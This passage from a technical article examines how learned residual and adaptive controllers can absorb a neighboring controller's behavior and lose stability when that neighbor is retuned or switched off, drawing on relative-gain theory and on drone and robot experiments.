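The learner controls $y_1$ with $u_1$, the neighbor controls $y_2$ with $u_2$, and the neighbor settles within each of the learner's steps.

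Suppose the neighbor holds $y_2$ fixed. If the learner raises $u_1$ by 1, the neighbor lowers $u_2$ by 0.8 to cancel the 0.8 degrees of warming this would cause in room 2. That cools room 1 by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 degrees, leaving it only 0.36 degrees warmer, so the learner's effective gain is 0.36.

The nominal controller adds the current error $e$ to its setting at each step, $u_1 \leftarrow u_1 + e$. Each step removes 36 percent of the error, which gives an error factor of 0.64. Training can raise the gain to 1/0.36 = 2.78, which removes the whole error in one step. If the first room should be one degree warmer, the learned controller raises its heater by 2.78, the neighbor lowers its own by 2.22, and the room warms by exactly one degree.

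Now replace the neighbor with a weaker one that follows the rule $u_2 = -K y_2$, where $K$ is its gain. Substituting the rule into the plant equations gives the learner's effective gain:

$$g(K) = 1 - \frac{0.64\,K}{1 + K}$$

A controller with gain $k$ has the error factor $1 - k\,g(K)$. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, and the temperature overshoots at every step if it is negative.

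| Neighbor | Effective gain | Error factor, nominal controller | Error factor, learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds $y_2$ fixed | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $K = 10$ | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| $K = 3$ | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.44 |
| $K = 1$ | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.89 |
| $K = 7/9$ | 0.72 | 0.28 | −1 |
| $K = 0.5$ | 0.79 | 0.21 | −1.19 |
| Off | 1 | 0 | −1.78 |

At $K = 1$ the learned controller still works, but the temperature swings between too warm and too cold, and the error takes about 20 steps to shrink to a tenth of its original size. Below $K = 7/9$ the swings grow. With the neighbor off, an error of 1 degree becomes 1.78, then 3.16, then 5.62, and keeps growing until a heater reaches its limit.

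The nominal controller is stable in every row, improves as the neighbor weakens, and performs perfectly when the neighbor is off. Someone who turned down the neighbor to steady conditions in the building would therefore see only benefits if they tested the change with the nominal controller alone.

Training with neighbors of every strength would have helped. If the learner had to use one fixed gain for all of them, the gain with the smallest worst-case error would be 1.47, which leaves 47 percent of the error after one step beside either the weakest or the strongest neighbor. This gain corrects errors much more slowly than the specialized controller does beside the neighbor it trained with, but it is stable beside all of them.

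The example exaggerates the effect of retuning the neighbor. A neighbor with an integral term would eventually hold $y_2$ fixed at any gain that keeps it stable, so retuning would change only how soon it does so. For controllers arranged in layers, Skogestad and Postlethwaite's rule of thumb is that the faster layer's exact settings matter little to the slower one if the faster layer responds at least five times as quickly. The rule holds only while the faster layer is in place, so switching that layer off remains a problem.

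### Relative gain

Chemical engineers have had a number for this effect since 1966, when Bristol proposed the relative gain. It is the response of an output to an input with the other loops open, divided by the response with those loops closed and holding their outputs fixed. For two loops, with $g_{ij}$ as the response of output $i$ to input $j$,

$$\lambda = \frac{g_{11}}{g_{11} - g_{12}g_{21}/g_{22}} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

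For the heaters this is 1/0.36 = 2.78. It equals the learned gain only because the open-loop gain happens to be 1.

The relative gain $\lambda$ also predicts what happens when the neighbor is switched off. If a controller learned to remove its error in one step while the neighbor held its own output fixed, the plant responds $\lambda$ times as strongly once the neighbor is off, and each step multiplies the error by $1 - \lambda$. The loop is stable only if $\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. If the controller had learned to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the error per step, the factor would be $1 - \alpha\lambda$. Correcting half the error per step would have kept the heaters stable, with a factor of −0.39.

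A relative gain of 1 means that closing the other loop does not change the gain. A relative gain between 0 and 1 means that closing it makes the plant more responsive. Suppose a warmer first room cooled the second, so that the coupling in the second equation was −0.8. The effective gain would be 1.64 with the neighbor on, and the relative gain would be 0.61. A controller trained with the neighbor on would only become sluggish when the neighbor stopped, leaving 39 percent of the error after each step.

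Some industrial plants have far larger values than the heaters. Skogestad and Postlethwaite calculate 35.1 for a distillation column model and regard values above about 5 to 10 as a sign that a plant is fundamentally hard to control. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (Svensen, Hørsholt and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.4 and 19.4 for two fuel loops in a cement-plant model with 755 differential equations. The conventional controllers tuned for these loops worked well together in simulation. By definition, the steady response to the kiln fuel with the other loops switched off would be about 19 times what it is with every other output held fixed, though the paper's results do not show how the loops behave in that case.

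These are steady-state figures, and the relative gain can depend on how fast things change. For a pressurized vessel in the same textbook, the relative gain is 1 for very slow changes, which suggests no interaction, but about 0.25 for swings with a period of ten minutes. Measurements taken only after everything settles would not reveal this interaction.

### When the sign flips

A negative relative gain means that the response changes direction when the other loop opens or closes. *Interaction*, a chapter from a control textbook, has an example with a relative gain of −1. With a neighbor of gain $k_2$, the steady-state response of the first loop is

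$$\frac{1 - k_2}{1 + k_2}$$

The first controller works well with the neighbor disconnected. The controller becomes sluggish as $k_2$ rises, and beyond $k_2 = 1$ every correction moves the output the wrong way. The chapter describes the system as already unstable at 0.8, but its equations put the stability limit at 1. The harm here comes from the neighbor becoming stronger, not weaker as in the heater example.

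*Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) tests tuning methods on a simulation of a standard laboratory plant with four water tanks. Two pumps supply the two lower tanks, whose levels the controllers regulate. Each pump sends some water straight to one lower tank and the rest to an upper tank that drains into the other lower tank. In this version of the plant, the indirect route has the larger effect. One more volt on pump 1 raises level 1 by 5 mm and level 2 by 29 mm, while one more volt on pump 2 raises level 1 by 24 mm and level 2 by 8 mm.

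Suppose an engineer pairs each pump with the tank it feeds directly. With the second controller off, if the first controller adds a volt to pump 1, level 1 rises by 5 mm and level 2 by 29 mm. With the second controller on, it holds level 2 steady by taking 3.6 volts off pump 2, which lowers level 1 by 87 mm. Level 1 therefore falls by 82 mm overall. The relative gain is 5 divided by −82, or −0.06.

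A correction trained beside the second controller would learn to slow pump 1 to raise level 1. If the second controller is then switched off, slowing the pump lowers the level instead. The correction responds to the larger error by slowing the pump further, until the pump reaches its minimum. By the formula above, the error factor is 1.06. A smaller positive $\alpha$ only makes the error grow more slowly, because $1 - \alpha\lambda$ exceeds 1 for every positive $\alpha$ when $\lambda$ is negative.

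Shu and colleagues call the negative value a sign of an integrity problem, and their controllers use the opposite pairing, with pump 1 controlling level 2. Their benchmark therefore provides a real set of gains but doesn't demonstrate this failure. The opposite pairing has a relative gain of 1.06, which looks nearly ideal. But when they tuned the two loops separately with a standard method, the result scored worse than leaving the pumps alone, because the tracking error was only slightly lower (21.7 against 22.7) and the benchmark also penalizes large pump movements. The steady-state relative gain can't explain this. The delay through the upper tanks and the conflicting targets, one level up and the other down, are more likely causes.

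A control system has "integrity" if it stays stable when individual controllers go in and out of service. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a theorem, first proved by Grosdidier and colleagues in 1985, for stable linear plants in which every loop has an integral term. If one loop has a negative steady-state relative gain, then at least one of three things is true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the system becomes unstable when that loop opens. Engineers can still tune such a system one loop at a time until it runs well, but Skogestad and Postlethwaite call the result a "hidden problem" because stability then depends on the loops staying in service.

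A control loop can stop regulating without anyone switching it off. When a valve is fully open or a pump is at full speed, its controller can do no more in that direction, and the effect on the other controllers is the same as if it were off. A neighboring loop may therefore stop regulating for a few minutes on the hottest day of the year and then resume.

For two loops, a positive relative gain guarantees that some pair of controllers with integral terms exists whose gains engineers can independently reduce to zero without instability, but training may not find such a pair. The heaters have a positive relative gain, yet the learned controller, unlike the nominal one, does not tolerate every neighbor in the table. The theorem is about linear controllers, so applying it to a neural network is an approximation that holds, at best, for small deviations around one operating point.

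### Into the weights and the extrinsics

In the heater example, the residual's share of the command is what the learned controller adds to the nominal one:

$$f(e) = (2.78 - 1)\,e = 1.78\,e$$

If the residual had trained with the neighbor off, it would have learned $f(e) = 0$, because the nominal controller is already perfect there. It therefore learned the weights that produce the factor 1.78 only because of the neighbor, even though its only input is the learner's own error. When the neighbor is turned off, the nominal controller by itself would leave no error, so the factor of −1.78 comes entirely from the residual.

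A real residual would mix this with corrections for friction, a wrong mass and so on. Silver and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't assume which aspect of the controller needs correcting, but this also allows the residual to learn the neighbor's behavior. Their algorithm also trains on random samples from a store of past transitions. If somebody retunes the neighbor halfway through training, the store will hold data from two effective plants, and the residual will fit a mixture of them. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, since their tasks involved no second controller.

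Rapid motor adaptation has a similar weakness in its first training phase, because none of the 17 privileged numbers that Kumar and colleagues chose describes another controller. If the simulation also contained a neighbor with fixed settings, the policy's weights would encode that neighbor's behavior, as a residual policy's weights do.

In the second phase, the adaptation module learns which motions go with which extrinsics, and a neighbor that affects the motion also affects this relationship. Suppose the learner's heater has an unknown strength $m$, normally 1, which the module has to estimate. While the neighbor holds $y_2$ fixed, one unit of command warms the first room by $0.36m$ degrees. The module learns to divide this warming by 0.36 to get $m$, and the policy learns to use a gain of $1/(0.36m)$.

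When the neighbor is switched off, a normal heater warms the room by a full degree per unit. The module divides by 0.36 and estimates the heater's strength as 2.78. That estimate is wrong, but the policy responds with a gain of 1/(0.36 × 2.78) = 1, which is correct with the neighbor off. The errors cancel because the module and the policy were both trained with the same neighbor running.

The cancellation works only if both networks can handle a strength of 2.78. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength between 0.90 and 1.10 in training, and they suggest the method works partly because the training situations should cover what the robot will meet. If the estimate stuck at 1.10, the gain would be 2.53 and the error factor −1.53, so the temperature would still swing out of control.

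If a neighbor first appears after training, the weights contain nothing about it, and it affects the correction only through the running estimate. A module trained alone would estimate the heater's output at 0.36 degrees per unit, about a third of its actual strength. The L1 controller of Cheng and colleagues would produce a similar error. If its nominal model is $y_1 = u_1$, the lumped disturbance includes the neighbor's contribution of $0.8u_2 = -0.64u_1$, which is identical to the effect of a motor losing 64 percent of its power. A technician reading either log would inspect a heater that has nothing wrong with it.

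## Why can a change in the neighbor go unnoticed, and when does adaptation cope with it?

Engineers usually start looking for a cause when an error appears. After a neighboring controller changes, the error may stay small for a long time because the plant is at rest or the correction compensates for the change. An adaptation module that keeps re-estimating conditions can often cope with the change, depending on how large and fast it is and how visibly it affects the recent motion.

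### A plant at rest

In the heater example, a neighbor that follows the rule $u_2 = -K y_2$ does nothing while its room is at the resting temperature, whatever the value of $K$. Lowering $K$ from 10 to 1 while both rooms are at rest therefore changes neither temperature. The learned controller loses most of its stability margin, but this shows only when the next disturbance causes the long alternating swings of the $K = 1$ case.

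No building is perfectly calm, of course. Suppose random drafts nudge the first room by about $s = 0.05$ degrees at each step. With $\rho$ as the error factor, the typical error is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

This gives 0.05 degrees at $K = 10$, 0.11 at $K = 1$ and 0.32 at $K = 0.8$, just inside the stability limit. The drafts do reveal the lost margin, but hardly anyone would react to 0.11 degrees. A change in gain would be easier to notice in a neighbor that was working against a standing error, because its output would change too.

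Real drones can also lose their margin with little visible change in how they fly. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a quadcopter with damaged propeller blades. With 10 percent of a blade tip missing, it followed nearly the same path as an undamaged drone. At 15 percent it sometimes lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30 percent it did so consistently. Damage, rather than a neighbor, was the cause, but in both cases feedback keeps the motion looking normal while the margin shrinks.

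### Different causes, the same history

An adaptation module can use only the information in its history. In the heater example, a healthy heater beside a strong neighbor looks just like a heater at 36 percent of normal strength with the neighbor off. If the neighbor settles within each of the learner's steps, no amount of data on the learner's own commands and temperatures can distinguish the two cases.

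At first this makes no difference, because the same command is right in both cases. It matters once the neighbor reaches its own limit. The healthy heater's response then jumps to one degree per unit, while the weak heater's stays at 0.36.

The learner can sometimes use timing to distinguish a reacting neighbor from a weak heater. If the neighbor reacts one step late, the room first warms by a full degree and then falls back to 0.36 degrees above its starting temperature, whereas a weak heater produces a 0.36-degree rise from the start. The learner can see this difference only if it measures faster than the neighbor reacts.

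Robots also have difficulty telling ordinary physical causes apart. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a heavier payload and higher friction both appear as "resistance to acceleration". *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) reports that different mixes of actuator gains, friction and inertia can produce similar joint motions. It proposes designing movements that distinguish the parameters, but a robot in the middle of a job may have no chance to perform them.

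*Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) comes close to showing a neighbor's effect inside a physical estimate. In its system of several devices, upstream devices reduce the intensity that reaches those downstream, but the simplified model it fits omits this interaction. Under a constant command, 50 episodes of data contained no information about four of the six unknown parameters, and more episodes would not have helped. The other two estimates were biased because they partly compensated for the missing interaction, and the true physical values did not give the best fit. These devices interact physically and have no separate controllers that somebody could retune, but an unmodeled controller would affect the fit in much the same way.

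Adaptation that attributes an error to the wrong source can do more harm than no adaptation. In *TAM*, Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm flip a cube using a policy trained on an idealized simulation of the arm. Without adaptation, it succeeded in 50 percent of trials. When an estimator inferred the arm's physical parameters during the motion and corrected for them, success fell to 34 percent. The likely reason, according to Son and colleagues, is that the short motion reflected the cube's forces as well as the arm's errors, which made it poor data for estimating the arm's parameters.

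Watching the neighbor directly would help, but it may not fully reveal the neighbor's objective. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that repeatedly plan ahead and execute the first action of each plan. Different objectives can make such controllers behave identically. If the neighbor has a linear policy with $m$ inputs and $n$ state variables, an observer can recover at most $mn$ unknown parameters of its objective, however long it watches. This may not matter for predicting the neighbor under its present settings, because the learner needs only its behavior. But two neighbors that behave identically today may respond differently when an engineer changes the plant or the planning horizon.

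### Corrections that hide the change

Fault-tolerant controllers are designed to hide faults. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) estimates faults in a drone's actuators and sensors and compensates for them before they spread through the control loop. Like L1 control, it subtracts its estimate of an actuator fault from the command, so an accurate estimate removes the fault's effect on the motion. It would cancel a neighbor's push in the same way if the push acted where the actuators act.

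Compensating for a change in the neighbor can leave the learner with a smaller reserve. Suppose two robots carry a crate, and the learner can lift with up to 100 newtons but needs only 60. If somebody retunes the partner so that it lifts 30 newtons less, the learner's adaptive correction raises its force to 90. The crate stays level, but the reserve has dropped from 40 newtons to 10. When a worker later puts a 2 kg tool on the learner's side, which takes another 20 newtons, the crate tilts. The tool looks like the cause, although the robot could have carried it before the retuning.

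*Prescribed-Performance Tracking Under Limited and Degraded Actuation* (2026) analyzes a related problem, in which weakening actuators leave less control available to keep the tracking error within a fixed bound. The controller for Son and colleagues' arm clips every corrected command at the motor's torque limit, so it cannot remove any mismatch that would require more torque.

Some designs fail more abruptly. *Adaptive Control with Rate-Limited Integral Action for Systems with Matched, Time-Varying Uncertainties* (Chen and Woolsey, 2025) limits both the size of the compensation and how fast it changes. If the compensation has reached its limit and the estimated disturbance is still larger, the formula resets the compensation to zero. An operator would then suddenly see a large error, possibly long after the change that used up the available compensation.

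An autopilot that corrects for uneven thrust also removes much of what would otherwise alert a pilot to it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust on one of its four engines and then went out of control. The captain restored stable flight only at 9,500 feet, and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board named the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

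A change in the neighbor is masked mainly by controllers that adapt and by ordinary controllers with an integral term, because they keep the error small after the change. A frozen residual without an integral term does this less well, so the change is easier to see in the error.

### What monitors watch

Most monitoring begins with the error. *AURORA* (2025), a system that designs and updates controllers automatically, looks for the source of a problem only after the average error over a recent window passes a threshold. It then attributes the problem to one of three sources. For example, if its simplified model of the plant is still accurate, it concludes that the controller is at fault. The crate robots would never have triggered this search before the tool arrived.

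An alarm on the size of the correction would have caught them earlier, at 90 newtons, but a heavier crate would have set off the same alarm. Extrinsics can also show a change that isn't visible in the motion, as they did on the oily sheet, but no entry specifically represents the neighbor.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) adds a level that monitors the adaptation. This level checks whether the estimated model can be used to design a controller, and it can freeze the estimates when the signals are unlikely to improve them. Freezing makes sense when the data contain little but noise, but it also means the estimates will not change if somebody retunes the neighbor while the plant is at rest.

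van Beers and colleagues computed a warning signal from the drone's rotor speeds that picked up lost stability before the flight path did. It reveals neither the cause nor how much margin is left.

### The case that adaptation solves the problem

There is a good argument that none of this matters much for a controller that keeps adapting, because it can do without the right explanation as long as it gives the right command. For the module of Kumar and colleagues, a retuned neighbor is another change in conditions, like a heavier load, and data from the old neighbor soon leave the half-second window. In the heater example, switching the neighbor off made the estimate of the heater's strength absurd, but the resulting gain was exactly right.

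Adaptation usually seems to cope with small changes. Xu and colleagues tested rapid motor adaptation on four simulated bodies while rescaling the physical parameters by up to 10 percent every 200 steps. Compared with constant conditions, reward fell only slightly for three of them, from 3,102 to 3,089 for a hopping robot, from 4,139 to 4,062 for a two-legged walker and from 9,281 to 9,121 for a running robot. The reward of a four-legged body fell from 1,033 to 623, though it was already poor under constant conditions. Methods that keep learning during operation can cope too. When Brito and McNamee varied the dynamics of a simulated walker, the average reward was 361 with their method and 233 with no adaptation.

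The most impressive case is *TAM*, a residual policy in which one network summarizes up to 12 seconds of the arm's motion and torques, and a second uses the summary to add a torque correction 1,000 times a second. On a real arm, Son and colleagues ran one low-level controller for 16 seconds, then switched to another that was absent from *TAM*'s training. The average tracking error under the new controller was 4.09 cm without correction and 1.04 cm with it. Clearing the history at the switch raised the corrected error to 1.51 cm. Data gathered under the old controller therefore helped with the new one, which suggests that the summary mostly described the arm rather than the controller.

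This residual survived the kind of swap that would have broken the one in the cruise-control example, because it receives the commanded torque as an input and was trained to make the arm respond to any torque as an ideal arm would. But the controller that changed was the nominal one, whose torques all pass through *TAM* on the way to the motors. A neighbor's forces reach the arm without passing through it. Son and colleagues trained *TAM* with random outside forces so that it would correct the arm's errors without correcting for the effects of objects. They warn that it may still mistake unfamiliar contact forces for errors in the arm.

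### Changes outside the trained range

Adaptation is less reliable when training did not include the kind of change that occurs. Xu and colleagues disabled one motor 200 steps into each run and counted only the reward earned afterwards. They compared rapid motor adaptation with a policy that had domain randomization but no history, and with their own method, which trains a network to give similar summaries to motions recorded under the same conditions, without tying the summaries to particular parameter values.

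| Simulated body | Domain randomization, no history | Rapid motor adaptation | Method of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 182 | 394 | 596 |
| Two-legged walker | 739 | 292 | 952 |
| Running robot | 1,593 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Four-legged body | 1,533 | 72 | 1,003 |

On two of the four bodies, rapid motor adaptation did worse than the non-adaptive policy. Xu and colleagues explain that no combination of the physical parameters used in training matches a dead joint, so no valid extrinsics exist for it. In their own method, the policy can treat a dead joint as one with extreme resistance because the two have similar effects. This helps only if training included effects of roughly comparable strength.

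By the same reasoning, a module should cope when a neighbor's gain changes within the trained range. If a neighbor that used to hold its position now yields to every push, that is a new kind of behavior, and the module may or may not cope with it.

Failures of this kind would usually be easy to notice. A walking robot falls over, and the heaters' growing swings and the water pump stuck at its minimum would be just as hard to miss. The cases that go unnoticed are milder. The loop stays stable but with less margin, or the correction still holds the error down but with less capacity to spare.

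A frozen residual keeps applying its old correction. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) measured how much this can reduce success, though its residual corrected a model's predictions, not a controller's commands. With a correction trained for a robot task with a shifted center of mass, the success rate was 72 percent under that shift. On the general task, it was 54 percent with the correction, compared with 85.3 percent for the original model without it. Anyone who still measures success should notice a 31-point drop, but could easily blame it on something else.

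### Speed and memory

Kumar and colleagues justify their module's slow updates by noting that extrinsics change relatively infrequently in the real world, which is true of floors and payloads. During training, their simulator redrew the conditions every 2.5 seconds on average. A neighbor with fixed settings can react quickly without causing trouble, because its reactions are a constant part of the effective plant. Adaptation has difficulty when the neighbor's behavior changes as fast as the module can estimate it, for instance when the neighbor switches modes several times a second. The module's window then always contains a mixture of behaviors, and Xu and colleagues found that rapid motor adaptation responds to mixed windows with an averaged estimate that represents neither condition well.

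Methods that estimate a lumped disturbance have a similar problem. Chen and Woolsey note that many of these estimators assume the disturbance varies slowly. But the disturbance depends partly on the controller's own commands, so aggressive corrections can make it change faster. A neighbor that responds to those commands would presumably add to this effect.

Slow neighbors cause a different problem, because their integral terms may contain errors accumulated before the learner's window. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) analyze a mathematically similar case, friction with a hidden internal state. They show that, under some regularity assumptions, a controller without history has a minimum performance loss proportional to how uncertain the hidden state remains given the current measurements. Removing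 this loss requires a window that covers the hidden state's memory. At 100 measurements a second, a memory of 5 seconds requires 500 steps, ten times the window of Kumar and colleagues.

Their experiments also show that a longer history alone does not ensure adaptation. With the longest memory, four of ten training runs of their own method either diverged or produced a policy that did not respond to the payload. Such a policy can look adaptive from its design without adapting to the conditions.

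How much history a robot needs depends on how quickly a change shows up in its observations. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a single past observation gave a four-legged robot most of the benefit of longer histories. A joint that loses power stops following commands almost at once, whereas a neighbor's slowly accumulating correction may take many seconds to show.

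### Lag after an abrupt change

A longer window keeps outdated data for longer. Suppose the learner in the heater example estimates its effective gain as the plain average over a window of 50 steps, and someone switches the neighbor off. The estimate then climbs from 0.36 toward 1 as new measurements replace old ones. It takes 11 steps to pass 0.5, and until then the learner's commands are too strong for the plant, so the error grows to about 30 times its initial size. With a window of 10 steps, the error grows to only 2.5 times its initial size before shrinking. The estimate ends up exactly right in both cases, so adaptation can succeed and still come too late to prevent a large error. An estimator that gave large swings more weight would recover sooner.

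*TAM*, which uses a 12-second history, also takes time to adapt. When Son and colleagues abruptly changed a simulated arm's physical parameters, the tracking error took 4.6 seconds to return to its steady level. Further training on motions that included *TAM*'s own corrections cut this to 1.7 seconds.

Some of the clearest measurements of adaptation to a partner that changes abruptly come from language models playing games, which are only an analogy for neighboring controllers. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, play 50 rounds against a scripted opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative opponent. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but each can choose a smaller reward that doesn't depend on the other. After each round, the model wrote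 a profile of its opponent's cooperativeness and competence and used it to choose the next move. A comparison model received the same history but wrote no profile.

In one experiment the opponent's traits switched at round 25, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. The table gives the accuracy of the model's judgments as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.

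| Game and trait | Profile, no switch | Profile, after switch | No profile, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, competence | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Stag Hunt, cooperation | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

After the switch, profiles still helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma, gave no advantage in the Stag Hunt, and made results worse for competence. The model often kept proposing cooperative moves for several rounds after its opponent had stopped cooperating, citing the earlier rounds as its reason.

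Abdurahman and colleagues instructed the model to look for stable, dominant patterns, which protected it against noise but slowed its response to a real change. The model also kept the whole history, so ten rounds after the switch, 25 of the 35 rounds in that history still came from the old opponent. An adaptation module with a half-second window should recover much faster. The result is more relevant to controllers with long memories and to engineers who still rely on their first description of a neighbor.

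None of these experiments retuned a neighboring controller while keeping the adaptation module frozen and recording the error, the remaining actuator reserve and the extrinsics. It is therefore unknown how often a retuned neighbor leaves the error unchanged, or how much reserve the correction uses in those cases.

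## What do experiments with drones and load-carrying robots show?

The closest evidence comes from drones that fly through each other's downwash and humanoid robots that carry objects with a partner. In most of these experiments, the learned correction kept working beside a neighbor it had not trained with. But in one set of drone flights, a correction learned from two drones did worse than no correction when four drones flew together. How far each result applies to a retuned neighbor depends on what the policy observed, what stood in for the neighbor in training, and what the researchers changed afterwards.

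### A drone that does not observe its neighbor

The residual policy of Zhang and colleagues adds a correction to a conventional flight controller's command 50 times a second. Of its 20 input numbers, twelve give the gap between the desired and actual state, four give the conventional controller's command, and four give the policy's own previous output. None of them describes the other drone. The correction can reach 10 m/s² of acceleration along the thrust axis, slightly more than gravity.

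In training, a random vertical force replaced the other drone. For the larger quadcopter, which has a mass of 0.85 kg and flies underneath, this force reached 4 newtons, about half the drone's weight. The simulator also scaled each propeller's thrust by a separate random factor between 0.6 and 1.2, and the drone's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this covers many different neighbors without a model of the airflow. If the upper drone approaches faster, the force on the lower one changes faster, as it would with a shorter period. A drone with a different shape or at a different height corresponds to a different amplitude. By the same reasoning, retuning the upper drone would only change the pattern of forces, and the residual should still work if the new pattern lies within the trained ranges.

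A simulated test with a more realistic model of downwash, based on airflow calculations and wind-tunnel measurements, supports the argument. The small drone was 25, 50 or 75 cm above the large one. The conventional controller left a lasting altitude error that grew with the downwash. The residual policy corrected this error, although it had not been trained with such a model.

In the real flights, the small drone flew 50 cm above the large one. The drones hovered, circled in the same direction, or circled in opposite directions so that the downwash hit the lower drone in bursts. The comparison included a model-based controller that calculates the extra thrust from the relative position of the two drones.

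| Lower drone's error | Conventional controller | Model-based rival | With the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, hovering | 12.0 cm | 11.1 cm | 8.8 cm |
| Position, circling in the same direction | 18.7 cm | 8.3 cm | 13.9 cm |
| Position, circling in opposite directions | 14.5 cm | 9.8 cm | 9.4 cm |
| Position, average | 15.1 cm | 9.8 cm | 10.7 cm |
| Attitude, average | 0.180 rad | 0.133 rad | 0.101 rad |

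On average, a residual correction with no information about the neighboring drone controlled position almost as accurately as one that had the neighbor's position, and it kept the drone more level. The position-aware correction was more accurate on average entirely because of tests in which the drones circled in the same direction, where the lower drone had to follow a path while staying in the downwash. The residual without neighbor information had been trained mainly for hovering.

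The gain over the conventional controller probably somewhat overstates the benefit of learning. That controller's lasting altitude error suggests that it had no integral term, and adding one might have produced part of the improvement without learning.

The docking flights come closest to switching a neighbor off. The small drone descended toward the large one, stopped its motors a few centimeters above it and dropped onto its back. With its motors off, the small drone produced no downwash, but it added 280 grams to the large drone's load. Later it restarted its motors and flew away. The residual's extra thrust grew during the approach, peaked after the landing and shrank to zero as the small drone left.

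The residual did not keep pushing against the downwash after the other drone had gone, as it would have if it had learned a constant push. This is most likely because its training forces were random, which left no constant push to learn, and because its inputs include the current error. In this respect it behaves more like a well-tuned feedback controller than a stored correction.

But the drones are a mild test, because at half a meter the upper drone blows air onto the lower one, while the lower one has little effect on the upper. Both also followed fixed paths, so the upper drone did not respond to what the lower one did, and no feedback loop could form between them. Both drones lost thrust to each other's airflow only in the last few centimeters of docking.

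Zhang and colleagues trained a separate residual for each drone and never swapped the upper drone's controller for another. They describe their residual as highly sensitive to position and attitude errors. Its commands oscillated at high frequency despite a penalty in the reward, and this could overheat the motors. High sensitivity could also use up the stability margin when a neighbor reacts to the drone's motion, though it does no harm when the disturbance is independent of that motion. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when a high-gain policy and an L1 controller together made their two-link arm vibrate.

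### Drones that observe their neighbors

Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *Neural-Swarm*, gave each drone the information that Zhang and colleagues left out. A network on board receives the relative position and velocity of every nearby drone and predicts the vertical force they exert together:

$$\hat{f} = \rho\left(\sum_j \phi(x_j)\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the relative position and velocity of neighbor $j$. The network $\phi$ maps each $x_j$ to a vector of 40 numbers, and a second network, $\rho$, predicts a force from the sum of these vectors. Summing lets the same networks handle any number of neighbors in any order. The flight controller then adjusts its thrust to cancel the predicted force.

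The network learned from measured forces, whereas a residual policy learns from a reward. For each moment of flight, Shi and colleagues multiplied the drone's mass by its acceleration, then subtracted gravity and the drone's own thrust. The remainder is the force of the surrounding air, regardless of which controller set the thrust, so they describe the learning as independent of the controller used.

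If this is right, the correction should also stay accurate when somebody retunes a neighbor. The neighbor will fly differently, but the same relative position and velocity should still produce the same force. This is an inference, and it may not hold when the neighbor carries a payload, because a loaded drone has to push more air downward than an empty one in the same place, and the network has no input for the difference.

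The controllers also affect which situations appear in the data. Without a correction, downwash drives the drones apart, so Shi and colleagues had to work up to close flight in stages. They flew two drones, trained a network, used it to fly closer, and repeated the process with more drones.

In the main test, 34-gram drones started at different heights on opposite sides of a cylinder and swapped sides, briefly lining up vertically 20 to 25 cm apart. The table gives the largest height error of any drone in six repeats.

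| Correction | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cm | 13.9 cm | 20.9 cm | 31.4 cm |
| Learned from 2 drones | 2.7 cm | 15.0 cm | 29.4 cm | no result |
| Learned from 3 drones | 2.6 cm | 8.2 cm | 14.0 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Learned from 4 drones | 2.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.2 cm | 15.0 cm |

The correction learned from two drones looks excellent when two are flying, but with four it made the worst error about 40 percent larger than with no correction. With three drones the difference is only 1.1 cm, too small to mean much for a worst case out of six repeats. All of these controllers had an integral term, but it did not compensate for the bad correction, presumably because the downwash changed too quickly.

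This is a measured case of a learned correction that became harmful when the drones around it changed, even though it could observe them. The cause was a change in the number of drones rather than a change in their software. The forces from several drones do not simply add up, and the two-drone flights contained no example of this. Tests under the training conditions alone would have given no reason to doubt the correction. More varied training data solved the problem, and the network trained with three drones halved the worst error with five.

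A follow-up, *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020), added larger drones of 67 grams and treated the ground as another kind of neighbor, with a separate $\phi$ network for each kind. Training covered twelve combinations of one to three drones, and the correction then worked in flights with five and sixteen. For a small drone near the ground with three small neighbors, adding up separate predictions would have been wrong by as much as 11.4 grams of force, a third of the drone's weight. Leaving out relative velocity raised the mean squared prediction error by 18 percent, so position alone is not enough to predict a neighbor's effect.

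Giving each kind of neighbor its own network makes part of the dependence visible, because an operator who adds a third model of drone can see that it has no $\phi$ network. A software update to a model that already has one would not be visible in this way. Neither study tested such an update, since all the drones in a flight used the same control method.

### Inferring a partner from the robot's own joints

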